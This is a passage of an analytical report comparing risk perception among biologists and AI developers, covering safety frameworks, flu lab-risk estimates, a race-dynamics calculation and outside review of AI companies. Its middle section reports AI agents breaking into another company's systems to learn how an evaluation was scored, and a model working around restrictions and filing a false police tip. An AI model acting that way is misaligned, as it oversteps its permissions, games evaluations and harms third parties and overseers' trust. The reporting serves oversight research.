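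The developers mostly worried about risks that could make the product fail. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate results, and 16 mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace. They paid much less attention to wider effects such as job losses, which are among the public's main concerns about AI. Privacy was a partial exception, since harm to other people was easier to take seriously when it could also lose the company a customer. Fourteen worried that an agent would leak company secrets or personal data, and one explained that clients always asked about this.

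Several of the reasons they gave resemble the biologists'. Nine said the technology was too new for established guidance, and one said there were "zero resources available". Twenty-two pointed to the engineering work that safeguards require. Fifteen said they had little control over risks from parts that other teams had built or that fell outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and regarded regulatory concerns as somebody else's job. But 11 gave certain risks higher priority because ignoring them could break the law.

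These results fit the view that incentives and institutions matter most, since the developers noticed what their jobs rewarded them for noticing. They fit less well with the idea that developers ignore uncomfortable problems, since some gave a risk higher priority because nobody knew how to fix it, and one called their own team's disclaimer "a crappy solution".

Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already worked on reducing risks, so their sample is clearly biased towards careful people. The study covers one company, and the three researchers who coded the interviews worked there at the time. The interviewers did not measure what the developers thought of their own intentions.

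### The dangers that AI companies list

Specialist teams at the leading AI companies decide which catastrophic dangers to look for, and their choices appear in the companies' safety frameworks. The table shows which sources of severe harm four of the largest companies include. A dash means that the company does not name that source among its framework's main areas of risk.

| Company | Outside misusers | The AI system | Accidents | Staff | Company leaders |
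|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, from individuals to state-backed teams | Yes | Partly, if training gives a model dangerous goals by mistake | Yes | Yes, in its recommendations for the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | — | Yes, but it considers existing controls sufficient | — |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | — | Yes, as "internal" malicious actors | Not separately |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, as loss of control | — | — | — |

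All four companies take outside misuse seriously, which is where the biologists were weakest. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. But people whose job is to think about catastrophe wrote these documents. The IBM developers, who build products, started from how their own systems might fail, much as the biologists thought more about laboratory accidents than about misuse.

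Ordinary mistakes receive the least attention in the table, partly because the frameworks cover only severe harm and companies deal with smaller errors under other policies. An omission therefore doesn't show that a company overlooked a danger.

Insider risk is a better test of whether developers' good opinion of themselves limits their search for hazards. Staff can often use new models weeks or months before anyone outside the company, sometimes in versions that lack the usual safety filters. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They recommend that companies report separately on insiders' means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A company that is sure of its employees' motives might be tempted to skip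 that part, but Delaney and colleagues recommend that it report evidence, such as how it vets staff and how often they have broken security rules.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) briefly discusses the risk that staff would misuse models with dangerous capabilities. The company concluded that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions were enough. It may be right, but the framework does not include the evidence for this judgment, so readers cannot tell how much it depends on trust in colleagues.

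Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI as wanting its safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The wording could include executives, but it does not address the fact that they, unlike other employees, may be able to change the rules, give themselves access or dismiss the people who are supposed to monitor them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of highly advanced models restrict what insiders can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, likewise includes AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power. The recommendation is evidence against the claim that people who believe in their own good intentions cannot imagine themselves as a danger.

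The recommendation applies only when AI can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up progress in AI. It is also one of a set of proposals for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders, but its plan does not mention the chief executive.

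Anthropic's general reason for separating the two lists is that the world could be less safe if one company paused while others continued. That is a weaker reason for delaying limits on a chief executive, which would probably burden a company much less than a pause would.

### What the companies had foreseen by 2026

A list of hazards is useful only if developers act on it, and by early August 2026 three companies had reason to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their AI agents had "gone rogue", as Osmonbekov (2026) put it in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*.

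In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation. No outsider had asked them to attack, and they were apparently not trying to cause a catastrophe.

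OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. In May it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers some internal uses of its models because a model might get around the company's oversight. In April, Delaney and colleagues had described harmful actions by internal models, and California's SB 53 already required large developers to explain how they managed that risk. OpenAI's failure came later, when it relied on safeguards that did not work.

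OpenAI's response suggests it reached a similar conclusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the incident to the need for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened controls across its research systems, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and began preparing a new version of its framework.

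Anthropic's incidents were less harmful, but one went unnoticed for longer. In October the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

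A false police tip is far less harmful than the events the safety frameworks cover. It was still a useful warning, because a company that takes two months to discover and report a minor unintended action may also be slow to notice the early signs of a serious one.

All three companies disclosed embarrassing failures, which gives some support to the favourable view of developers but is weak evidence about their motives. As Delaney and colleagues note, Californian law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Companies also have a reason to disclose an incident first when an outside organisation might discover it and publish its own account.

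## How expected benefits and worse rivals change the risk people accept

Developers who have found a hazard still have to decide whether to go ahead. They often defend going ahead by arguing that the benefits justify the danger, or that somebody else would do the work anyway. Biologists used both arguments long before AI companies existed, and two researchers recorded them doing it.

### What biologists argued in 25 seminars

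Between October 2004 and May 2005, Dando and Rappert led discussions of dual-use research at 24 universities in the United Kingdom and one in Germany. They used departments' regular seminars, so they reached working scientists who had no special interest in weapons. Audiences were usually smaller than forty. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* (Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, 2006) reports that the organisers contacted 85 departments, so those that agreed may have been more open to the subject than most.

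Each slide described a case or a proposed policy and asked a question about it, such as whether anyone should have done the mousepox experiment or whether a national review system would help. The organisers let everyone speak who wanted to, and pressed speakers to explain their assumptions. They recorded the sessions, analysed the transcripts separately, and counted how often different people made the same argument in 15 of the seminars.

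Participants said more than ten times that a given experiment was inevitable. They argued that controls were futile because if one institution stopped an experiment, another would do it. One compared restraint to "trying to stop the sun rising tomorrow morning". Dando and Rappert had expected to find a point at which people became worried, and had prepared a slide on recreating the 1918 flu virus as an extreme case. They dropped the slide because participants thought that work was inevitable too.

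They then tried to show that science depends on choices by describing how much the American government had decided to spend on biodefence. This changed little, and open confrontation ended the conversation. They had more success when they waited for a participant to mention funding and then asked how that fitted with inevitability. Some participants also argued that publishing a result was harmless because other laboratories would struggle to repeat it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone could soon do the same work.

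Participants argued between five and ten times that dangerous experiments aid defence, because they help scientists design countermeasures and alert governments to threats they have overlooked. Some added that the mousepox result might be useful in other fields, such as gene therapy.

Participants said more than ten times that a national review system would delay harmless research, and more than ten times that people would evade it. One expected that the only scientists to submit their plans would be "the very sorts of people we don't need to worry about". This remark assumes that scientists with good intentions pose little risk, and it overlooks the possibility that other people will misuse their results.

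These counts are a rough guide to what biologists believed, because they record statements rather than people. The organisers also kept asking about inevitability, which probably made it come up more often. It was rare for more than a tenth of an audience to have heard of the mousepox experiment, so many of the arguments were first reactions. Participants brought up the pressure to publish on more than ten occasions, and one group agreed that the rule was now "publicise or perish".

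### The closest arguments from AI companies

The claim of inevitability closely resembles the replacement argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which also starts from the assumption that the technology is coming regardless. But the biologists mostly argued that abstaining would make no difference, whereas Anthropic argues that it would make things worse, so only Anthropic's argument needs a comparison belief. Dando and Rappert thought that many of the biologists saw themselves as small cogs in a large system, but the head of a leading AI company has much more influence over whether and how soon the technology arrives.

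Anthropic's claim that serious safety research needs the largest models is the nearest equivalent to the argument from defence. Both arguments justify making something dangerous in order to learn how to control it. The likeness is looser here because a biologist who makes a dangerous virus to prepare for a natural outbreak is studying a threat that might appear anyway. An AI company is largely studying a threat that it and its rivals are creating, and it also sells the models.

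AI companies also make a version of the third argument. Anthropic's warnings against falling behind the frontier and against pausing alone reflect the biologists' fear that only careful people will hold back. The biologists used this fear to oppose compulsory review, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory testing of every frontier company. His conclusion fits the argument better, since a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of being careful. The objection that people will evade the rules is also weaker in AI. One seminar participant pointed out that a biologist could work in a garden shed, but the few companies that build the leading models are well known.

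### A quarrel over the risk of flu research

People who weigh benefits against dangers rarely put figures on either. After experiments produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals, the American government in 2014 paused new funding for research that might make flu and certain other viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and, unusually, estimated how many people such research on flu might kill by accident.

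They started from records of American laboratories that handled dangerous microbes and toxins. Staff at one high level of containment had caught 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent, which makes the chance of a laboratory causing a pandemic roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year. They assumed that the pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The result was between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They give the smallest death toll from a pandemic as 2 million, but this looks like a slip. Their own assumptions give about 17 million, and only that figure leads to the 2,000.)

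Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged the estimate could be too high, because most of this work took place in laboratories with extra protection, and because a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other levels of containment, and because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

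Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had led one of the bird flu teams. Rozell recounts in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* that when Lipsitch presented the figures at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." A month later, Fouchier published his own numbers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, estimating that a member of his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on far less than once in 33 billion years. Even if every such case killed 1.4 billion people, a rate of once in 33 billion years would mean about 0.04 expected deaths a year.

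The upper ends of the two estimates of how often an outbreak would begin differ by a factor of about 40 million. Part of the gap, as Klotz (2015) pointed out, is that Fouchier expected one infection per million laboratory-years, while the American records suggested 2 per thousand. The table breaks down the whole gap and gives the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby raised in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

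| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The risk depends on the number of people with access, and his laboratory has ten | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
| Only infections with viruses count, and the American records contain none | 4 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents, and staff abroad had caught viruses |
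| Better equipment, training and staff | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | For many microbes, the accident records already reflect vaccination |
| Prompt drug treatment | 5 | The records already reflect treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated staff are less infectious | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the figure, and quarantine also requires someone to notice |
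| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 | This conflicts with the original reason for the research |

Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) together lower Fouchier's estimate of the risk by a factor of 100,000. Without them, his method gives one outbreak in about 330,000 years. He admitted that nobody knew exactly how effective each safety measure was, and described his figures as conservative.

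The absence of virus infections is also weaker evidence than it looks. When an event has not happened in N laboratory-years, statisticians usually put the upper limit on its yearly rate at about 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with. The true limit is higher, because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses.

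Fouchier also multiplied the effects of the safeguards together, as if one mistake could not defeat several of them. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. People elsewhere who handled it would have had no special vaccine and no reason to go into quarantine. If such a mistake had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an outbreak each year, the total yearly risk would be at least that high, however small the risk from other accidents.

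Fouchier was right that an average for all laboratories can overstate the risk at an unusually safe one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that assessors should make some allowance for extra protection. But his estimate depended heavily on his belief that his laboratory was much safer than others, and he chose the figures for that difference while his own line of research was under threat. He disclosed that he worked in the field, received European and American funding for it and held a related patent. His critics also had a position to defend, since they had already argued against such experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the assessment.

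The two sides also disagreed about benefits. Fouchier wrote that the research had substantial benefits for public health and might eventually help scientists predict and prevent pandemics. The affect heuristic would produce this combination of low estimated risk and high estimated benefit, but so would an accurate assessment of safe and useful research. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that assessors should compare the experiments with the next best use of the same money, such as safer flu research, rather than with doing nothing. They also argued that if Fouchier's viruses might not spread well between people, as he argued, then the experiments were less useful as well as less risky, because they were supposed to show which natural viruses threaten people. Fouchier answered that animal experiments can teach scientists how viruses spread through the air even if the results need checking before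 anyone applies them to humans.

A later assessment was much closer to the critics' view. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in all such American research at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, and considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk. Fouchier's figures imply that a hundred laboratories like his would start an outbreak only once in 330 million years. Gryphon's estimate suggests that his figures were a poor guide to the risk across the field, though it does not prove him wrong about his own laboratory.

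Rozell doubted that any single assessment would end the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier dismissed the American accidents partly because nobody had caught an infection, while his critics thought the accidents showed that safety procedures fail. Rozell also defended Fouchier's dislike of using expected deaths to measure risk. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing 999 people and a 99.9 per cent chance of killing one have the same expected toll, but most people would regard them as different moral choices.

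Readers could at least see where the disagreement lay because the steps were published. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong is harder to dispute this way because it is one overall judgment, rather than a figure calculated from stated assumptions.

### What AI researchers expect from AI

The best evidence on how AI researchers weigh benefits against risks is a University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Of the researchers questioned in 2024, 87 per cent thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public, the figures were 57 per cent and 28 per cent.

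The two groups differed more about benefits than about harms. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. But when choosing possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. If optimism had kept the researchers from seeing danger, they would probably have chosen fewer or milder harms. However, the list did not measure how likely or severe they thought each harm was, so optimism could still have lowered those judgments.

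O'Donovan and colleagues also asked each researcher to name their biggest worry. The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent). Only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence. Nearly a quarter mentioned some form of bad use, including overuse and blind trust. Fewer blamed the people who build AI, with 3 per cent naming the pursuit of profit, 3 per cent irresponsibility and 2 per cent the conduct of technology companies.

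This pattern fits developers who trust their own intentions and expect the danger to come from others, but it would also appear if users really are the main danger. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, noticed that few researchers described a particular misuse or who might commit it. A general worry about "the wrong hands" is little help in designing a safeguard. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects in the real world, which counts against the idea that researchers simply blame users.

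Many of the researchers also believed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, with 51 per cent agreeing and 24 per cent disagreeing. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although they also worried more often about existential risk or control. People who expect a technology to arrive whatever they do may see little point in waiting, but enthusiasm for it could equally make its arrival seem certain.

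The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about frontier companies. Only about 5 per cent of the people invited completed it, and most of the final sample worked at universities or research organisations. The researchers came from 92 countries, whereas the public survey covered only Britain, though the researchers based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest. People who think a technology does more harm than good are also less likely to make a career of it, so working on AI may not be what made the researchers optimistic. The researchers also answered two years before AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

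### When replacing a worse rival lowers the risk

According to the replacement argument, a careful developer should build a dangerous technology because a less careful one would otherwise do so. To see what this argument requires, suppose that a careful company's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 4 per cent chance.

If the careful company builds and this stops the rival from building, the risk is 2 per cent. If the careful company abstains, the risk is 4 per cent multiplied by the chance that the rival builds. Building therefore lowers the risk only if that chance is above 50 per cent. More generally, the chance has to exceed the company's own risk divided by its rival's.

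Now suppose the company has overrated its own care and its true risk is 3.5 per cent. It is still safer than its rival, but the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent. A modest error in estimating its own risk has made a fairly easy condition hard to meet. Companies that regard the technology as inevitable may not notice the change, because they already put the chance that a rival would build it at nearly 100 per cent.

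The argument is weaker when both companies build. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or about 5.9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the rival had built alone. The careful company has made the world more dangerous, even though its own risk is half its rival's. Taking some of the rival's customers does not help unless the rival builds less or builds more safely.

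| | Careful company's risk is 2% | Careful company's risk is 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rival builds | 4% | 4% |
| Only the careful company builds | 2% | 3.5% |
| Both build | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Rival's risk would have to fall to this level for both building to be no worse than the rival alone | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The last row shows how much a company must lower its rival's risk to break even if it joins a race without displacing anyone. A company with a risk of 2 per cent must roughly halve its rival's risk, and one with a risk of 3.5 per cent must cut its rival's risk by seven-eighths. When there are more rivals to influence, the company can break even by lowering each one's risk by less. With three rivals at 4 per cent each, a company with a risk of 2 per cent would break even by lowering each of theirs to about 3.4 per cent.

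Real risks are unlikely to be fully independent. If all companies use the same flawed safety method, their models might fail in the same circumstances, and an extra company would then add less risk than these figures suggest. But an extra competitor may also make the others rush. If the rival's risk rises from 4 to 5 per cent as a result, the total risk with both building is 6.9 per cent.

The replacement argument therefore holds only if the company really is safer than its rivals and either displaces them or makes them safer. Sincerely believing that it is the careful one does not make either condition true. Several companies could each believe this about themselves and build for that reason, although at most one of them can be the safest.

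### The companies' replies and the November 2026 statement

AI companies mostly reply that they make rivals safer, and do not usually claim to keep rivals from building. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is one such argument. The calculation above shows that a small improvement across several companies could suffice, but his anecdotes about rivals copying Anthropic's practices do not show that the rivals' risk fell enough.

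Safety research could have the same effect if companies share what they find. Lipsitch and Inglesby's point about the next best use of resources applies here. The benefit of Anthropic's research is the difference between what its staff discover at the frontier and what they would have discovered elsewhere, perhaps with access to another company's models. Anthropic's claim that some research requires the largest models is a reason to think this difference is large, but it is a better reason to study such models than to race to build the next one.

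The third reply is that leading companies can help get good laws passed. A law that halved every rival's risk would meet the condition in the first column of the table, and Amodei's experience with Claude Mythos Preview led him to ask for stricter rules. However, a company can claim credit only for the part of a law's benefit that depended on the company being at the frontier. Legislators might have passed the same law after an accident or a warning from academics.

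OpenAI takes a different approach in its Charter, where it promises to help a safety-conscious rival that is ahead instead of competing with it. This would avoid the case in which both developers build the technology. But the promise would reduce the danger only if OpenAI were willing to recognise a rival as safety-conscious, and a strong belief that it was safer than its rivals would make that harder.

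Critics challenged Anthropic's version of the argument on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. They signed a statement, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

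The number of signatures is weak evidence of the size of the risk. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all have the same complaint. But the charge of racing challenges the weakest part of the replacement argument. A company that tries to be first is likely to speed up its rivals, and may add to their risk without replacing any of it.

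Anthropic had already answered this criticism in general terms in the Responsible Scaling Policy, where it argued against pausing alone. That November, Amodei called for rules to limit the pace of AI and its use to improve itself. Those positions are consistent if Anthropic would slow down under a rule that bound everyone. But they don't rebut the charge that it is "not a safe AI company", because a company can be safer than its rivals without being safe. In the invented example, the careful company has half its rival's risk but still has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe.

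## Whether well-meaning researchers accept outside review

Companies and laboratories that overestimate their own caution are unlikely to notice the mistake themselves, so it matters a lot whether they let outsiders check. American and British biologists have said in surveys what kinds of checking they would accept, and a dispute over two bird flu papers showed how some biologists responded when reviewers objected. AI companies gave outsiders much more access in 2026, though mostly on terms the companies set.

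### What American biologists said they would accept

In the 2007 survey, American life scientists gave their views on 18 possible controls on dual-use research. The table gives selected results from the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*.

| Proposed control | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Lead researchers make the first assessment of their own work | 87% |
| Professional societies have codes of conduct | 82% |
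| Scientists formally assure their institution that they are assessing their work | 67% |
| Funding agencies make applicants attest that they have considered misuse | 60% |
| Journals have policies on publishing dual-use research | 57% |
| The authorities restrict access to dangerous microbes and toxins more tightly | 47% |
| Institutions review grant proposals for dual-use research before submission | 41% |
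| The federal government increases its oversight | 26% |
| Someone restricts publication of findings with potential for misuse | 21% |

About 40 per cent of respondents supported reviewing grant proposals, and about as many opposed it. On federal oversight, 46 per cent were opposed and 27 per cent neutral.

Support was highest for control by the scientist doing the work and much lower for control by the government. This may reflect trust in fellow scientists, but the controls also differ in how much they can restrict a project. Lead researchers who assess their own work still make the decision themselves, and a code of conduct rarely stops anyone.

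Respondents also knew little about some of the measures they supported. Two-thirds did not know whether their own professional societies had a code that covered dual-use research. Among those who thought they belonged to a society with such a code, 85 named the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had no code of conduct for its members.

### Trust in colleagues or worry about cost

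Scientists could reasonably oppose outside review without thinking that scientists are especially trustworthy. Review takes time, and officials may not understand the work. One respondent wrote that formal procedures would "hamper a great deal of innocent research" without making anyone much safer.

The National Academies found almost no relationship between respondents' support for self-assessment and their support for federal oversight, with a correlation of 0.03. If respondents favoured self-assessment because they distrusted the government, its strongest supporters should have been the least keen on federal oversight, but this would have been hard to detect because nearly everyone favoured self-assessment. Respondents who wanted more federal oversight were also more likely to want institutions to review grant proposals, with a correlation of 0.38. Respondents seem to have differed more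 in how much oversight they wanted than in who they wanted to provide it.

There are also signs that respondents' views depended on how much a measure would burden them. Tighter limits on access to dangerous microbes were more popular than review of grant proposals by researchers' own institutions, even though the government would have enforced the limits. Fewer than one in ten American life scientists could legally work with the listed microbes and toxins, so the limits would not have burdened most respondents. Those who had worked with them supported the limits slightly less, averaging 3.0 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3 for the rest. This difference could reflect the added burden, but people who work with a dangerous microbe may also be more confident that they handle it safely.

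Scientists who already worked under outside rules generally accepted the need for them. In 2008 Victoria Sutton, a law professor, surveyed researchers at federally funded biodefence centres. Of the 201 who replied, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate the listed microbes and toxins, although Sutton and others also reported that the existing rules were burdensome.

British scientists gave similar answers. McLeish and Nightingale (2005), in *Effective Action to Strengthen the BTWC Regime*, describe a survey with 68 usable responses, mostly from senior people who had worked with dangerous microbes or toxins. Asked who should be responsible for preventing misuse, 76 per cent chose the institutions that do the research and 71 per cent chose the scientific community. Yet 58 per cent thought formal government regulation, after consultation with scientists, was the best way to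 introduce new measures. Some respondents wanted consistent standards, and one called for outside auditing with "sanctions that pose a real threat" to people who break the rules.

These respondents also cared which part of government would be involved. Sixty-eight per cent favoured giving the Health and Safety Executive, which had inspected British workplaces since the 1970s, a central role in developing and applying formal rules. Only 21 per cent thought the police should be responsible for preventing misuse. This suggests that scientists prefer regulators who are familiar and technically knowledgeable, and that "outsider" is too broad a category. But more than half of the sample had already dealt with biosecurity issues, often with government officials, so they were probably more comfortable with regulators than most biologists are.

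A better question would vary only the reviewer. Researchers could describe the same two-week review, with the same form and the same power to refuse, but tell half the respondents that biologists from their own field would run it and the other half that equally expert people from outside the field would. If support were lower for the outsiders, the likely reason would be that respondents trust people in their own field more. If support fell only when the review took longer, the likely reason would be the extra time. About 360 people in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in support from 41 to 31 per cent, so the 2007 survey was large enough to have included this test.

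Asking scientists about themselves would also help. The 2007 questions were about lead researchers in general, so the answers cannot show whether scientists would exempt their own laboratory from a review that they wanted for a competitor's. Such a difference would suggest that they trust their own laboratory more than the competitor's.

### The review of two bird flu papers

In late 2011 *Science* had a paper from Fouchier's team, and *Nature* had one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams had made airborne bird flu viruses. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, reviewed both papers. In December it made a unanimous, non-binding recommendation that the journals publish them without the details that would help someone repeat the experiments.

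Fouchier and Kawaoka disagreed with the board but did not defy it. Fouchier's institution announced that his team had reservations but would follow the advice. Kawaoka argued publicly that the research was urgent because bird flu viruses in nature were already a threat. In January 2012 both men joined a group of about 40 flu researchers who voluntarily paused such experiments. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The researchers set its terms and decided when to end it.

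Fouchier was less cooperative when the reviewer had legal power. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and his institution later challenged the requirement in court. This single case suggests that scientists may accept advice more readily than a requirement to get permission, even for the same paper.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February heard unpublished information about the experiments and concluded that the journals should eventually print both papers in full. In late March the advisory board met again, reversed its position and voted to support publishing revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. According to Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), the board explained that new information had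 made the papers seem less immediately useful for causing harm and more useful for public health.

Review may have worked well here, since the board listened to the researchers and corrected a mistake. One member disagreed, and complained in a letter leaked to the press that the second meeting was biased towards finding a solution and "more about how to get us out of this difficult situation" than about weighing risks and benefits.

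It is hard to say who was right, because the board had no agreed method for weighing future benefits against future harms. It cited a framework it had written in 2007, but Rappert points out that this framework described who should review what and did not specify how to do the weighing. Without such a method, researchers can have a lot of influence over the people reviewing their study because they know the most about it. This helps if the researchers judge their own work well, but if they don't, the reviewers may adopt their mistakes.

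The review also came only after the experiments were finished, so the board could affect only what people read about them. Rappert makes a similar point about the papers on the 1918 flu virus, which came from a long series of funded and published studies that someone could have reviewed much earlier.

### Why journals and funders flagged so little

The bird flu papers were exceptional. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors had agreed on voluntary guidelines for modifying or rejecting papers whose potential for harm outweighed their benefits. Rappert collected figures on what editors and funders found in the years that followed.

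| Screened by | Material | Flagged for extra scrutiny | Refused for security reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Grant proposals | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant proposals | 2 | 0 |

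Two counts differ on how often the microbiology society's journals acted on a concern about a manuscript. In one, editors modified four papers and declined to publish two, out of more than 16,000. In both, the rate was below 1 in 2,500.

Rappert offers two readings of these low numbers. One is that scientists and reviewers miss the dangers because few of them know what to look for. The system depended heavily on researchers recognising problems in their own work, which also gave them a conflict of interest. In the 2007 survey, 1 per cent of respondents had warned an editor that a manuscript they were reviewing might threaten national security, and 63 per cent had reviewed manuscripts without ever doing so.

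The other reading is that scientists deal with the problem before any reviewer sees it. In the same survey, 38 people (2 per cent) had modified a manuscript because of worries about misuse, and 24 (1 per cent) had decided not to submit one. These are counts of people, whereas the journals counted papers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that researchers made decisions that never appeared in the official record.

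Some scientists may overlook dangers, and those who do need reviewers who know about security. Others may quietly censor themselves, in which case the danger may be smaller than it looks, but nobody is checking whether they withhold the right things. In 2013, one team combined private judgment with outside advice when it discovered a new type of botulinum toxin that had no effective treatment. The researchers consulted several American government agencies and withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until someone could develop an antitoxin.

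Rappert also describes features of the reviews that would have kept the numbers low no matter who the reviewers were. Reviewers looked at one experiment at a time, and each experiment usually added only a little to what other scientists had already published. They generally assumed research would bring benefits but wanted evidence of the risks. Most did not know what a terrorist group could do or wanted to do. A reviewer under these conditions would approve nearly everything, including some work a better-informed reviewer would have questioned. The numbers may also have been low because very little of the research was dangerous.

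### Who reviews AI companies, and on whose terms

Outside reviews of frontier AI differ mainly in how much the company controls. In an invited review, a company asks an outside group to examine something on terms they both accept. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes stricter terms for a later review. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication, though it did neither.

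When a company contracts for an outside review, it pays the reviewer. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

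Embedded reviewers work inside the company. In October, Anthropic started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

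The law can require outside review. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models without the company's consent.

| Review | Who picks the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What the reviewer may publish | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
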